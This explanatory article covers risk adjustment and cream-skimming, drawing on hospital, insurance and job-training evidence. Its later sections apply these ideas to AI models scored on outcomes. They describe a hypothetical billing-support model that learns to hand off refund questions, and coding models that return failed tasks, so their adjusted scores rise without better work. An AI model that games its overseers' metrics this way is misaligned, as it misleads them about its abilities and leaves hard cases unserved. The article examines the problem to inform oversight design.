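# Agents' private knowledge of case difficulty as a limit on risk adjustment

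## Judging agents by results when some cases are harder

Risk adjustment is a statistical method, best known for its use in health care, for comparing the results of people or organisations whose work differs in difficulty. A surgeon who operates on frail patients will lose more of them than an equally good surgeon who operates on robust ones, so ranking the two by raw death rate makes the first look less skilled. The same problem arises wherever an evaluator, such as a regulator, an insurer or an employer, judges an agent by how its cases turn out. The agent may be a person, a firm or an AI model, and a case is one unit of its work, such as a patient, a member of an insurance plan, a job-seeker or a programming task. When the agent is an AI model, the evaluator is usually called an overseer.

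Disputes over such comparisons go back at least to 1863, when Florence Nightingale published figures showing higher death rates in London hospitals than in provincial ones. Smith, Mossialos and colleagues recount in *Performance Measurement for Health System Improvement* that one critic called the comparison fallacious because it set "apple-cheeked" country labourers with rheumatism against the sickly mechanics of Soho and Southwark. Others pointed out that many provincial hospitals refused dying patients and those with consumption or fevers, while the London hospitals took everyone. Hospitals choose whom to refuse, though not where their patients live, and a hospital that expects its death rate to be published can take the effect on that rate into account when it refuses patients.

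A patient's outcome depends on how effective the treatment is, how well the staff carry it out, the patient's initial condition, and chance. An evaluator judging the quality of the staff's work has to separate its effect from those of the other factors. Risk adjustment deals with the patient's condition or, more generally, the difficulty of the case.

### The observed-minus-expected score

The evaluator first records some features of each case as it stood before the agent began work. Call these features x, and call the result y, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. From a large pool of past cases the evaluator then estimates E[y|x], the average result among cases with features x. The formula that turns recorded features into an expected result is the risk model. An agent's score is the average, over all its cases, of

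y − E[y|x]

or observed minus expected. A score of zero means that the agent did as well as the average agent does on cases with the same recorded features.

Suppose easy cases succeed 90% of the time and hard ones 50%. Agent A handles 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones, so its expected success rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. Agent B has the opposite mix, so its expected rate is 58%.

| Agent | Easy cases | Hard cases | Expected | Observed | Observed minus expected |
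|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 58% | 60% | +2 points |

On raw results, A leads B by 22 points. A's easier mix of cases accounts for a 24-point advantage, so after adjustment B leads by 2. The adjustment also changes agents' incentives. Under raw scoring, an agent with 100 cases gains 0.4 points on average each time it swaps a hard case for an easy one, so five swaps gain it 2 points, as much as B's entire lead in performance. Under adjusted scoring, the agent's expected rate rises by the same 0.4 points, so the swap gains it nothing, provided that cases labeled "easy" really are alike in difficulty.

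Trauma surgeons use almost exactly this score. Ghorbani, Ringdal and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of risk-adjusted survival in two Scandinavian Level-I trauma centres*, compared university hospitals in Stockholm and Oslo. If a patient's predicted probability of survival was Ps, survival added 1 − Ps to the hospital's total and death subtracted Ps. Saving a patient with a 30% chance of survival added 0.7, and losing one with a 95% chance subtracted 0.95. The raw death rate was 3.2% in Stockholm and 5.6% in Oslo, but Oslo also had far more severe injuries. Adjustment cut the difference between the two averages from 2.4 patients per 100 to about 0.6, still in Stockholm's favour, though the medians put Oslo ahead. Differences in case mix may also explain some of the remaining gap, because the risk model had no term for patients' other illnesses, and serious ones were about twice as common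 in Oslo. The model also applied a single age penalty to everyone over 54.

Some evaluators divide observed results by expected results instead of subtracting. In *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018), the New York State Department of Health divides each hospital's observed death rate by its expected rate and multiplies the ratio by the statewide rate. The department calculates the expected rate from about 40 characteristics of each patient, which hospitals report. For bypass operations in 2015, the observed death rate was 3.14% at Maimonides Medical Center and 2.11% at Buffalo General Hospital. Their expected rates were 2.28% and 1.25%, and adjustment reversed the order, to 2.14% for Maimonides and 2.62% for Buffalo. Subtraction would have produced a tie, with each hospital 0.86 points above expectation, but the same excess gives a higher ratio when the expected rate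 is lower. The confidence intervals of the two adjusted rates overlap almost entirely, so the reversal is poor evidence about which hospital was better.

### Choosing cases and choosing effort

Besides fairness, the other reason to adjust scores is that agents respond to them, and more strongly when money is at stake. CMS's *Risk Adjustment and Risk Stratification Overview*, a guide from the agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance programme, therefore treats adjustment as even more important where scores determine bonuses and penalties. Adjustment is meant to discourage cream-skimming, which is raising one's score by taking easier cases instead of doing better work. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith apply the term to publicly funded job training centres that serve the people who will raise the centres' measured performance.

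An agent can skim by choosing which cases to take. A surgeon can decline a patient, or an insurer can design its benefits so that the chronically ill go elsewhere. New York's health department left patients in cardiogenic shock, a condition with dangerously low blood pressure, out of its published results so that surgeons would feel free to operate on them without worrying about their results. It excluded 610 such cases in three years, about 1% of all heart operations. Surgery may be the best chance these patients have, but the registry data do not always show how great the risk is.

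The other way to skim is to accept every case but put little effort into the hard ones. Koning and Heinrich (2013), in *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*, call this "parking", where a firm keeps a hard-to-place client but does almost nothing for them. They studied unemployed and disabled workers whom the Dutch benefit administration assigned to private firms between 2002 and 2005, when contracts moved towards paying only for clients who got a job. Firms could send clients back, though this might hurt their chances of future contracts, and Koning and Heinrich could count these returns separately from clients who never turned up.

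Parking, or neglecting clients with poor prospects, leaves no direct record, so Koning and Heinrich had to infer it from how quickly the successful clients found work. They reasoned that staff who concentrate on the most employable people will place them sooner. Faster placement could also mean that the firms were working harder for everybody, but placement rates did not rise for clients with poor prospects, which fits parking better. Both skimming and parking showed up mainly in small groups of clients, where a few failures could cost a firm a lot, and were minimal in large ones. Neither had much effect on the programme's overall results. Koning and Heinrich also doubt that social service providers in general skim as often as people suspect.

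Agents that cannot refuse hard cases may park them instead. This may have happened in similar programmes in Australia and the United Kingdom, where firms could not return anyone. Agents do not always put the most effort into the easiest cases. Koning and Heinrich cite research on Chicago schools, which officials judged by how many pupils reached a proficiency standard. Pupils far below or far above the standard lost out, because extra teaching for them would hardly have changed the school's figure. To ration effort this way, an agent needs some idea of how much difference its work would make, as well as how hard each case is.

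### Other reasons for a good or bad score

Poor work differs from cream-skimming, although the two can look alike. Newhouse, Buntin and Chapman (1999), in *Risk Adjustment and Medicare*, write that an insurer paid a fixed sum per member is tempted both to attract members who will cost less than that sum and to stint on care for the members it has. An agent that stints on everyone does worse work on the same cases, so a score based on results should fall. Stinting becomes the effort form of cream-skimming when the agent stints on the least promising cases.

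Chance matters more than the example of A and B suggests. With B's mix of 100 cases, chance alone gives the success rate a standard deviation of about 4.7 percentage points, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance. B would need about 2,200 cases for that lead to equal two standard deviations. In the New York figures, one hospital had a single death in 31 bypass operations. Its adjusted death rate was 4.75%, three times the state average, with a confidence interval from 0.06% to 26.44%.

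A risk model does not have to predict luck that nobody could foresee. Newhouse and colleagues give the example of a person hit by a drunk driver. Treatment may be very expensive, but no insurer could have known to avoid that person. Agents can select cases only on the part of the result that somebody can foresee. A risk model may therefore be adequate even if it leaves most of the variation in results unexplained, and a model that explains a good deal of the variation may still be inadequate.

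Misreporting severity is a separate problem, in which the agent keeps the same cases but makes them look harder on paper. MedPAC, the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicare, estimates the effects of selection and recording separately for the private plans that insure over half of the people in Medicare. According to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), members who cost less than their recorded features predict will raise payments to the plans by roughly 11% in 2026, while fuller recording of diagnoses, some of it fraudulent and some merely thorough, will leave the plans' risk scores about 4% too high. MedPAC does not attribute the 11% to scheming by insurers. People who seldom see a doctor may prefer private plans for their own reasons, which would have the same effect on payments. A favourable mix of cases may therefore result from cream-skimming, but does not prove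 it.

### AI models as agents scored on results

Developers of AI models now rely heavily on outcome-based training, which rewards a model for its results, regardless of the steps it took. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual loop. The training program picks a task, such as a mathematics problem, and the model makes several attempts. A checking program gives each attempt a 1 if the answer is correct and a 0 if it is not. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely and attempts like the failures less likely, and moves on to the next task. For programming tasks, the check may consist of running the code, according to *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey that names the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as the standard example of the approach.

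The alternative is to reward intermediate steps as well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these process rewards as more informative but harder to collect than outcome rewards, which are easy to collect wherever an automatic check exists but don't show which step led to success. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points out that a model can consistently earn reward while relying on wrong intermediate steps. Training on outcome rewards strengthens whatever behaviour tends to come before a good score, whether or not the developer intended it.

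Tasks differ in difficulty, just as patients do. *F-GRPO* (2026) begins its analysis by giving each task its own probability of being solved by the model. In the basic training loop, the model does not choose its tasks, so it cannot improve its results by refusing hard ones. An agent that may decline work, hand it over or decide how long to persist has more opportunity to avoid hard tasks. Its overseer then has to ask, as Nightingale's critics did about the provincial hospitals, whether better results reflect better work or easier cases.

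Evaluators can adjust results for case difficulty using only the information they have recorded. In 1986 the agency in charge of Medicare published hospital death rates for the first time, together with the rates its risk model predicted. At the hospital with the largest gap between the two, 87.6% of the Medicare patients had died, against a prediction of 22.5%. Smith and colleagues report that it was a hospice for the terminally ill. The staff had private knowledge, meaning information about a case's likely result that the agent can act on and the risk model does not contain. Because the model lacked this information, the hospice looked terrible. An agent free to choose its cases could use such information to look excellent, by taking patients who are healthier than their records suggest. Newhouse and colleagues expected insurers' idea of a "good risk" to shift toward such patients as payment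 formulas improved.

How much an agent can gain in this way depends on how much it knows about a case's difficulty that the risk model leaves out. There are decades of evidence on surgeons and insurers. It is less clear whether capable AI models know more about the difficulty of their tasks than their overseers can model, whether outcome-based training is especially vulnerable if they do, and which scoring methods would help.

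## The argument that selection survives risk adjustment

A hospital database may record that a patient has diabetes but not how severe it is. A risk model built on that database can be right about diabetics on average, but a surgeon who treats severe cases will still tend to score worse than one who treats mild ones. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) give this example in *Is More Information Better?*, a study of report cards, which publish the death rates of heart surgery patients by hospital or surgeon. They argue that the people who treat a patient probably know more about the patient's condition than even the most detailed database records. A surgeon who uses that knowledge to pick patients is practicing residual selection, which is cream-skimming that remains after risk adjustment because it relies on factors the risk model omits.

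Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent's adjusted results affect its reward, whether in money, reputation or permission to go on working.
2. The agent can influence which cases count towards those results.
3. The agent has a signal, s, that helps to predict a case's result even for someone who already knows the recorded features, x.
4. Selecting cases on s costs the agent less than it gains.
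5. No other motive, such as professional duty, outweighs the gain.

If all five hold, the agent does better by selecting on s than by taking cases as they come. This can happen even if the agent is honest and the risk model is well made, because a model can predict the right average for every group it defines while some cases in each group are easier than others.

### How much the agent gains

As before, a case adds y − E[y|x] to the agent's score. An agent that also sees s has a better forecast of the result, E[y|x,s]. The difference between the two forecasts,

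m = E[y|x,s] − E[y|x],

is what the agent can expect the case to add to its score if it does work of ordinary quality. Across all cases with the same x, m averages zero, because the risk model is right about the group as a whole. An agent that takes whatever comes therefore gains nothing from s. An agent that takes only cases with a positive m scores above zero without working any better.

Suppose the risk model predicts a 60% success rate for a group of cases. The agent can tell which half of the cases have an 80% chance of success and which half have a 40% chance, so m is +20 points for the better half and −20 for the worse. If the agent declines the worse half, it succeeds in 80% of its cases against an expected 60%, and scores +20. If another agent of equal skill takes the declined cases, that agent scores −20, and the total number of successes stays the same.

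A better risk model reduces the gain from selection. Suppose the evaluator records a new factor that halves the unseen spread, so that cases rated at 60% actually succeed either 70% or 50% of the time. Declining the worse half then yields 10 points instead of 20. When selecting has no downside for the agent, the incentive to select disappears only if m is zero for every case.

Most signals come in degrees. Suppose that m follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and that selecting is free. The agent keeps the half of its cases in which m is positive, and on average they beat expectation by

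E[m | m > 0] = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ.

Success rates cannot go above 100%, so the normal curve is an approximation that works best when σ is small. The square of σ is the knowledge gap, which is the variance in results that the agent and the risk model predict together, minus the variance that the risk model predicts alone. Because the gain is proportional to σ, an evaluator must close three-quarters of the gap to halve the gain.

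Selecting cases usually takes effort. If the effort of finding and securing each case is equivalent to c points of score for the agent, it keeps only the cases where m exceeds c.

| Cost per kept case | Share of cases kept | Average m of kept cases | Net gain per case on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80σ | 0.40σ |
| 0.5σ | 31% | 1.14σ | 0.20σ |
| σ | 16% | 1.53σ | 0.08σ |

A cost as large as σ removes about four-fifths of the net gain, although the few cases the agent still selects look better on average than those it would select at a lower cost. If the cost falls on refusals instead, for example as a lost fee, the agent refuses only cases where m is below −c, and the net gain shrinks by the same proportion. These rules suit an agent that cares about its total score. An agent that cares only about its average has reason to be more selective, until the loss of volume starts to hurt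 it.

*How does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2011) develops the argument for private Medicare plans, which do well when their members' costs are low. It writes a member's cost as b + v, where b is the average cost of people with the same recorded features and v is the member's difference from that average. The government's formula cannot predict v, but the plan may be able to. If the government pays the same amount for every member, a plan profits equally from a low b and a low v. Once the payment rises with b, the plan has less reason to avoid people with a high b, but it still earns an extra dollar for every dollar by which a member's v is lower.

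In the model, plans select harder on v after risk adjustment, because adjustment makes sicker members acceptable to them and the costs of sick people vary more. Brown and colleagues suggest that it should be easier to find a cancer patient who will cost $100 less than predicted than to find such a person among those with no recorded illness. If plans did not change whom they enrolled, adjustment would reduce what the government overpays. Once they do change, the overpayment in the model may go up or down.

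### Who feels the reward

Some agents may give their scores little attention. Dranove and colleagues mention surveys suggesting that report cards had little effect on decisions. An organisation may also care about its score while the staff who choose its cases do not. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) describes an American job training programme created by a 1982 law. States could adjust each centre's targets for the local economy and the characteristics of its trainees. A successful centre could add as much as 20% to 30% to its regular budget but could not pay the money out as bonuses, so the case workers who accepted or rejected applicants had no direct financial stake in the score.

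Heart surgeons are more exposed, because New York and Pennsylvania both began publishing death rates for individual surgeons in 1992. The premise about reward is most likely to hold when the person who picks the cases is also judged on the results, as these surgeons are.

### Duties to accept cases

An agent that must take every case can still influence which cases it gets. Private Medicare plans have to accept anyone in their area who wants to join, and at the same price. Brown and colleagues list several ways a plan can influence who wants to join, including targeted advertising, benefits that appeal to some groups more than others, and extra help with enrolment for the people it prefers. They cite a Kaiser Family Foundation finding that 57% of the plans offered free or discounted gym membership, while patients with serious conditions had to pay more of the cost than in the government's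 own programme. *Identifying Undercompensated Groups Defined By Multiple Attributes in Risk Adjustment* (2021) adds two more methods, noting that insurers choose which doctors and hospitals belong to their networks and which drugs cost members more.

These methods are imprecise. A gym membership may draw healthier people on average, but the plan learns nothing from it about any one applicant, so a duty to accept does limit how finely a plan can select. Enforcing the spirit of the duty is harder. An employer that offers its staff several plans could threaten to drop any plan that skims, but Newhouse (1996), in *Reimbursing Health Plans and Health Providers*, points out that skimming is difficult to detect and that most of the plan's members benefit from it, at least for a while, and might well resist losing the plan.

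Hospitals have less scope than insurers to select patients, according to Newhouse, because physicians decide whom to admit and the law forbids hospitals to "dump" Medicare patients. A hospital can still invest in facilities for profitable treatments and neglect the others. Hospitals have even less choice in emergencies. Heart attack patients nearly always stay at the hospital where they first arrive, and Dranove and colleagues assume that report cards do not change who those patients are. But bypass surgery is elective in the vast majority of cases. Even a hospital that cannot choose its heart attack patients can choose which of them have a bypass, and only those patients enter the bypass statistics.

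A surgeon can even remove a bypass from published results that cover only isolated bypasses by performing another procedure at the same time, an observation cited in Fong's *Evaluating Skilled Experts* (2007). The premise requires only this kind of partial influence. An AI model's influence depends on how its developers assign tasks and treat unfinished ones.

### Weak signals and fuller records

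Agents can gain from selection even if they know only a little more than the risk model. In a group with a 60% success rate, suppose that s lets the agent explain an extra 1% of the variance in results. Then σ is about 5 points, and free selection gains about 4. Chance can easily hide a gain of that size among 100 cases, but over many years the gain builds up while luck tends to cancel out. Newhouse makes the same point about insurers, who need to explain only a modest part of the remaining variance to earn a substantial reward. An adjustment formula must therefore be close to perfect before it greatly reduces the incentive to select.

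For insurers the gap looks much larger than 1%. Brown and colleagues report that Medicare's formula explained 11% of the variation in the following year's costs, and that plans can predict at least 20% to 25%. Taken at face value, these figures imply a knowledge gap of at least 9% of the variance, which makes σ at least three-tenths of a standard deviation in costs. Newhouse's calculation gives a similar figure for what is predictable. Lasting differences between people account for 15% to 20% of the variance in yearly spending, and the tendency of an unusual year to carry over into the next adds about four points. But the calculation relies on people's past spending, which an insurer may not know for someone who hasn't joined yet, so it is a better guide to what is predictable than to what a particular plan can act on.

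Even if an evaluator recorded everything that bears on the result, so that no feature of a case was hidden, m might not be zero. Braverman and Chassang (2021) explain why in *Data-Driven Incentive Alignment in Capitation Schemes*. The more features a payer uses, the fewer past patients share any one combination of them, and the less precisely the payer can estimate what such a patient will cost. Using only a few features makes the estimates stable but groups together patients who differ.

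An insurer with its own records can identify patients whose costs the payer overestimates and attract them. Its gain is the covariance between its choices and the payer's errors, and it can profit even if every feature of every patient is public. Braverman and Chassang work through a stylised example in which selecting patients is free and the payer has one past record for each type of patient. The payer's loss, averaged over the whole population, is about 19% of the average cost of care when it bases payment on a few patient features and about 5% when it uses them all. Using all the features therefore removes about three-quarters of the loss. The rest comes from the insurer's private knowledge of where the payer's predictions are wrong, even though it sees no more of the patient than the payer does.

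Agents may also avoid hard cases without any private knowledge, for two reasons that Dranove and colleagues describe. First, weak surgeons may fall further behind good ones on sick patients than on healthy ones. Suppose an average surgeon saves 98% of healthy patients and 90% of sick ones, while a weak surgeon saves 97% and 82%. The weak surgeon scores 8 points below average on sick patients but only 1 point below on healthy ones, and can avoid most of the shortfall by treating only healthy patients. Second, surgeons may fear bad luck. Results vary more among sick patients, and a few unexpected deaths that put a surgeon at the bottom of the rankings may do more harm than a few unexpected survivals do good. Evidence that agents avoid hard cases is therefore not enough to show that they know anything the risk model omits.

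### The cost of selecting

Newhouse's warning about weak signals applies to a plan that can tell people apart without effort or expense, but in practice selecting takes effort and loses business. When Medicare began paying hospitals a fixed sum per admission in the 1980s, hospitals gained a reason to avoid expensive patients, yet Newhouse found only modest signs that they did. This may be because Medicare's payments mostly exceeded the hospitals' costs and many beds were empty. A hospital in that position loses money by turning away almost any patient.

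By the same reasoning, selection should be more common where demand exceeds capacity. A surgeon with a long waiting list who declines one patient operates on another instead, and loses little income. Surgeons also examine patients before operating anyway, so they learn about a case's difficulty without extra work. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay for advertising and redesign its benefits before it can act on what it knows.

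Fong assumes that surgeons will always know more about a patient's risk than the scoring system does, and concludes that evaluators can limit the harm from selection but can't eliminate the temptation to select while adjustment remains imperfect. This is a stronger claim than the derivation above supports, because an agent has no reason to select if m never exceeds the cost of selecting, however imperfect the risk model. An evaluator can reduce m by recording more about each case, or raise the cost of selecting by making refusals costlier.

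### Professional ethics and other motives

Surgeons and social workers have aims besides their scores, and sometimes they put these aims first. *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (1996) examined everyone who applied to one centre in the American job training programme over two years. The centre earned rewards when its trainees found jobs and good wages, which gave case workers a reason to accept the most employable applicants, but they preferred the least employable. The study suggests that the targets may have counteracted the case workers' own preferences. The last premise failed in this case, though the study covers only one centre, whose staff could not receive the rewards personally.

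Surgeons themselves, however, report that publishing results makes them less willing to operate on high-risk patients. The review *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a survey in which New York heart surgeons compared two patients at equally high risk. One needed a bypass, for which the state published results, and the other needed repair of a torn aorta, for which it did not. Of the surgeons surveyed, 66% said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. Because the risk is the same, a general reluctance to operate on very sick people cannot explain the difference. Fong cites another New York survey, in which 62% of surgeons had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, primarily because of public reporting. Most of the trainees in *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons’ Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery* likewise believed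 that published results had made surgeons averse to risk. It notes that a surgeon may get no credit for accepting a complex case but could be suspended or lose their job if the patient dies.

These answers are good evidence that ethics does not stop scores from influencing which patients surgeons accept. They are weaker evidence of residual selection, because the questions were about high-risk patients in general. Surgeons who distrust the adjustment or fear bad luck may refuse a patient whose risk is fully on record, even if they know nothing about the patient that the risk model leaves out.

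In the derivation, a conscience that makes refusal unpleasant acts like a penalty for refusing. The agent still refuses cases, but only those where m is far below zero, which for a surgeon means patients much more likely to die than their records suggest. Good intentions can even encourage skimming. In the model of Heckman and colleagues, a centre that cares only about its trainees' lifetime earnings may still pick applicants to raise its score in a year when it has no reward, because winning a reward would let it do more for the next year's trainees. A devoted surgeon who fears losing a licence could reason the same way.

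### Size and harm

The argument shows the direction of the effect but not its size, which depends on σ and on the cost of selecting. Both have to be measured, which studies of Medicare and heart surgery have tried to do. Whether selection does any harm depends on what happens to the cases that agents turn away.

Dranove and colleagues note that steering bypass surgery towards healthier people does harm if the sickest patients benefit most from it, but may do good if surgeons were previously operating on too many very sick patients. In Fong's model, patients lose when a good surgeon avoids them, but a risky patient may be better off if a bad surgeon declines to operate and the patient then finds a better surgeon or has a different treatment. Braverman and Chassang consider selection legitimate when it follows what an agent is good at, so an insurer with an excellent programme for giving up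 smoking ought to attract smokers. They consider it illegitimate when it follows features that predict a patient's cost but not which insurer would provide care more cheaply.

Heckman and colleagues found little harm from selecting job trainees by their prospects. They used an experiment in which 16 centres admitted some accepted applicants at random and turned the rest away. Over the next 18 months, training had no effect on earnings for roughly the lowest-earning fifth of women, and a fairly constant positive effect from there up to the 90th percentile. Over most of that range, favouring women with better prospects would have produced about the same total benefit as not doing so. The estimate assumes that training does not change how people rank by earnings, and that everyone costs the same to train. It also does not address fairness, and under the programme's founding law, centres were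 meant to serve those most in need as well as those who could benefit.

Selection can also make scores less accurate even when it harms no patient. In Fong's model, bad surgeons improve their results more by avoiding risky patients than good surgeons do, because the difference in performance between them is larger on difficult cases. When both avoid these patients, their scores move closer together and understate the difference in skill.

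## What an agent can know about a case that its evaluator does not

A surgeon can know things about a case that the risk model omits. Some facts about the patient may be unrecorded, or recorded in a form that takes expertise to interpret. Others may emerge only once the operation has begun. Surgeons also know which operations they do well. An evaluator can remove part of this advantage by recording more, but that does little to offset an agent's knowledge of its own strengths, and patients may be better off if the agent uses that knowledge.

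### Facts that nobody recorded

Surgeons can often see that a patient is frail, and they can roughly judge walking speed by watching the patient cross the consulting room. But *The frail patient undergoing cardiac surgery* notes that the two main risk scores in heart surgery leave out frailty, cirrhosis of the liver and the function of the heart's right ventricle. *Gait Speed improves EuroSCORE II prediction* tested whether walking speed adds to one of these scores in 241 patients aged 60 or over at 12 Brazilian hospitals. Of those who took six seconds or more to walk five metres, 32.4% died in hospital or had a major complication, against 15.1% of the others. The slow walkers also had worse risk scores, but their odds of these outcomes were still 2.36 times as high after adjustment for the score. The confidence interval runs from 1.17 to 4.76, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

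Rare facts can matter even more. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) describes how Massachusetts changed its risk model for stenting, in which a cardiologist opens a blocked artery through a thin tube. In late 2005 the state added a variable for patients who arrived in a coma, needed resuscitation before the procedure or needed a machine to support their circulation during it. Over the next two years, 96 of 5,588 patients with shock or a severe heart attack met the definition, and 69.8% of them died, compared with 4.5% of the rest. These 1.7% of patients accounted for over a fifth of the group's deaths. A cardiologist at the bedside could not have overlooked these conditions, but the risk model had no term for them until late 2005.

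A risk model can omit a fact about patients and still be fair to those who treat the sickest. Shahian and colleagues cite a study of 494,955 bypass operations at 1,002 hospitals. In the fifth of hospitals with the highest expected death rates, 20% fewer patients died than the model predicted. This is good evidence that surgeons don't hurt their scores by accepting patients whose high risk is on record. But it does not show whether surgeons can improve their scores by avoiding the frailer patients among those with the same predicted risk.

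For an AI model, the unrecorded fact might be a flaw in the task. An overseer may classify programming tasks by language and length, while the model opens the files and finds that the instructions contradict the tests its code must pass.

### Facts on record that only the agent can interpret

Some facts are in the evaluator's files but not in a form that a risk model can use. Shahian and colleagues mention risk factors that registries collect but modellers leave out because too many entries are blank or too few patients have the condition. Other facts are in scans and clinical notes.

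Kovach, Lipinski and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Outcomes of PCI Among Patients Ineligible for Surgical Revascularization*, studied 6,192 American veterans who received stents for serious coronary artery disease. Medical records showed that 842 of them were ineligible for bypass surgery. After adjustment, these patients' time to death was about 20% shorter than that of the others. When Kovach and colleagues also adjusted for the anatomy of the blockages and the complexity of the procedure, the difference shrank to about 16%, and the confidence interval included no difference. Part of what the surgeons knew may therefore have been visible in the scans, once somebody had turned them into data. But the difference shrank only slightly, so most of the surgeons' information may have come from elsewhere.

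Whether an agent's knowledge is private also depends on which risk model the evaluator uses. In *Outcomes of Medical Therapy Plus PCI for Multivessel or Left Main* (2023), patients ineligible for bypass surgery died soon after stenting at over four times the rate that the stenting risk model predicted, but at about the rate that surgical risk models predicted. Surgeons' estimates of the risk were considerably too high. But an agent that overestimates every patient's risk can still rank patients correctly, which is enough to select among them.

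Braverman and Chassang call such facts "observable but not interpretable". An overseer of AI models has the full text of every task, but the risk model may use only a few features of that text. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used language models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads, to predict whether the models would solve mathematics and programming problems. These predictions, made before the model had written anything, were generally better than predictions from a problem's length or the words it contained.

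### What the agent learns partway through

An agent may start a task with no information beyond what the risk model uses, and learn a great deal more as it works. This extra information matters only if the agent can still opt out, that is, decline, hand over or abandon the case so that it does not count as an ordinary failure.

In the earlier example of cases rated at 60%, an agent scored +20 by declining the half that was less likely to succeed. An agent that could tell the halves apart only midway through would score the same by dropping that half then. If it waits until it knows the results and drops every failure, it succeeds in all the remaining cases and scores +40. An agent that can drop cases this late can exclude even failures caused by bad luck that nobody could have foreseen.

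Shahian and colleagues report that auditors in New York found some hospitals' submissions were missing cases in which the patient had died. Auditors can catch this by comparing the submitted list with the operating room's log. If the overseer leaves returned tasks out of the score, a coding model that hands a task back to the user after its own tests fail is also selecting cases after seeing the results.

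### Knowledge of one's own strengths

A case may be hard for everyone or hard for one agent in particular. The earlier derivation assumed work of ordinary quality, so an agent's expected gain from a case, m, depended only on the case. Without that assumption, m has two parts:

m = d + a

Here d is how much better the average agent would do on the case than the risk model predicts, and a is how much better this agent would do than the average agent. A surgeon who has rarely operated on patients with previous heart surgery may expect a to be negative for such a patient, even if the risk model exactly predicts how the average surgeon would do.

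More detailed records can bring d closer to zero, but they don't change a, the difference in skill that the evaluator wants to measure. The evaluator could adjust for a by predicting each surgeon's results from that surgeon's own history, but that would excuse poor work.

Lugoloobi and colleagues studied AI models using about 4,000 problems from an American mathematics competition, each with a difficulty rating based on students' results. The models' activations predicted their failures better than these ratings did, and difficulty for the model diverged further from difficulty for students when the model reasoned for longer. An overseer who rates tasks by how hard people find them would miss part of what makes them hard for the model.

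### Selection under perfect risk scores

*Beyond Statistics* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2015) shows why even a perfect risk score might not end cream-skimming, although economists had generally assumed it would. The paper calls a score perfect if, once it is known, no other characteristic predicts a person's spending under a given insurance contract. People with the same score may still respond differently to another contract.

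Their evidence comes from 1.6 million people with Medicare drug insurance between 2007 and 2009. These plans had a coverage gap: once a person's yearly drug spending passed a threshold, the amount they paid themselves rose from an average of 34 cents per dollar to 93 cents. An unusually large number of people ended the year close to the threshold, presumably because they stopped filling some prescriptions. They were more likely to be young, male and in good health. Medicare's risk scores rose smoothly through the threshold and did not distinguish them from other people. The scores therefore combine how ill people are with how strongly they respond to price.

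In the accompanying model, each person has a level of necessary spending, λ, and a responsiveness to price, ω. Someone who pays a share p of the price uses care until another dollar's worth is worth only p dollars to them, which gives

spending = λ + ω(1 − p).

The government's plan is free to use (p = 0), so it pays λ + ω for each member. A private plan can tell necessary care from the rest and pays for λ only. Take two people with the same perfect score:

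| | Necessary care (λ) | Extra care when free (ω) | Cost in government plan | Cost in private plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $8,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Ben | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The government pays the private plan $10,000 for either of them, so the plan saves $2,000 on Ann and $5,000 on Ben. But Ben also gives up more by joining. In the model, the extra care is worth half its cost to the person who uses it, so Ben needs at least $2,500 in compensation and Ann needs $1,000. Suppose the plan returns each dollar of forgone care to the member, minus a fixed charge of $1,500. Ben joins and comes out $1,000 ahead, while Ann stays out because she would lose $500. The plan earns $1,500 from Ben without having to identify him. It only has to know roughly how ω varies among people with the same score and offer terms that suit those with a high ω.

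A perfect score makes the d part of m zero for everyone but leaves the a part. No amount of data on spending in the government's plan would remove a, because the data describe how people behave in that plan. Einav and colleagues show that such selection is possible in theory, but say they did not establish that it occurs in practice. An overseer could have the same problem even after perfectly estimating how difficult tasks are for models without tools, because some of those tasks will be much easier for a model that can run code and others will be no easier.

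### Acting as if one knew

The private plan in this example selects people without information about any individual. A trained AI model might even select tasks without any estimate of their difficulty.

Consider an AI model that answers customers' billing questions and can hand any of them to a human, in which case the question does not count toward its score. The risk model predicts a 70% chance of success on every question, but the AI model resolves 90% of ordinary questions and only 50% of those that mention a refund, which are half the total. If training rewards observed minus expected results, attempts at refund questions score −20 points on average, and handing them over scores zero. Training will gradually make the model more likely to hand over questions that contain the word "refund". The finished model attempts only ordinary questions and scores +20. If asked whether refund questions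 are hard, it might answer no, or give an answer unrelated to what it does.

The word "refund" still meets the definition of private knowledge, because it predicts the result, the model can act on it, and the risk model ignores it. The average score of the cases an agent keeps can be written without mentioning belief:

average score = Cov(k, r) / Pr(k = 1)

Here k is 1 for a case the agent keeps and 0 for one it drops, and r is the observed-minus-expected result the case would produce if the agent attempted it. In the example the covariance is 0.1 and the agent keeps half its cases, which gives 0.2, or 20 points. An agent that cheated deliberately but made the same choices would get the same score, so intention doesn't affect how far the score misleads, though it matters for blame and perhaps for predicting what the agent will do next.

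The definition excludes some behaviour that looks like knowledge. If the company gives the model a new tool that makes refund questions as easy as the others, the model may keep handing them over out of habit. The word no longer predicts the result, so the model is avoiding these questions without private knowledge and gains nothing by it. Lugoloobi and colleagues observed a milder mismatch between behaviour and difficulty. Models wrote longer chains of reasoning on problems that people find hard, even when the models solved those problems reliably. A model that declined tasks because people find them hard would gain little if its overseer had already adjusted for human difficulty ratings.

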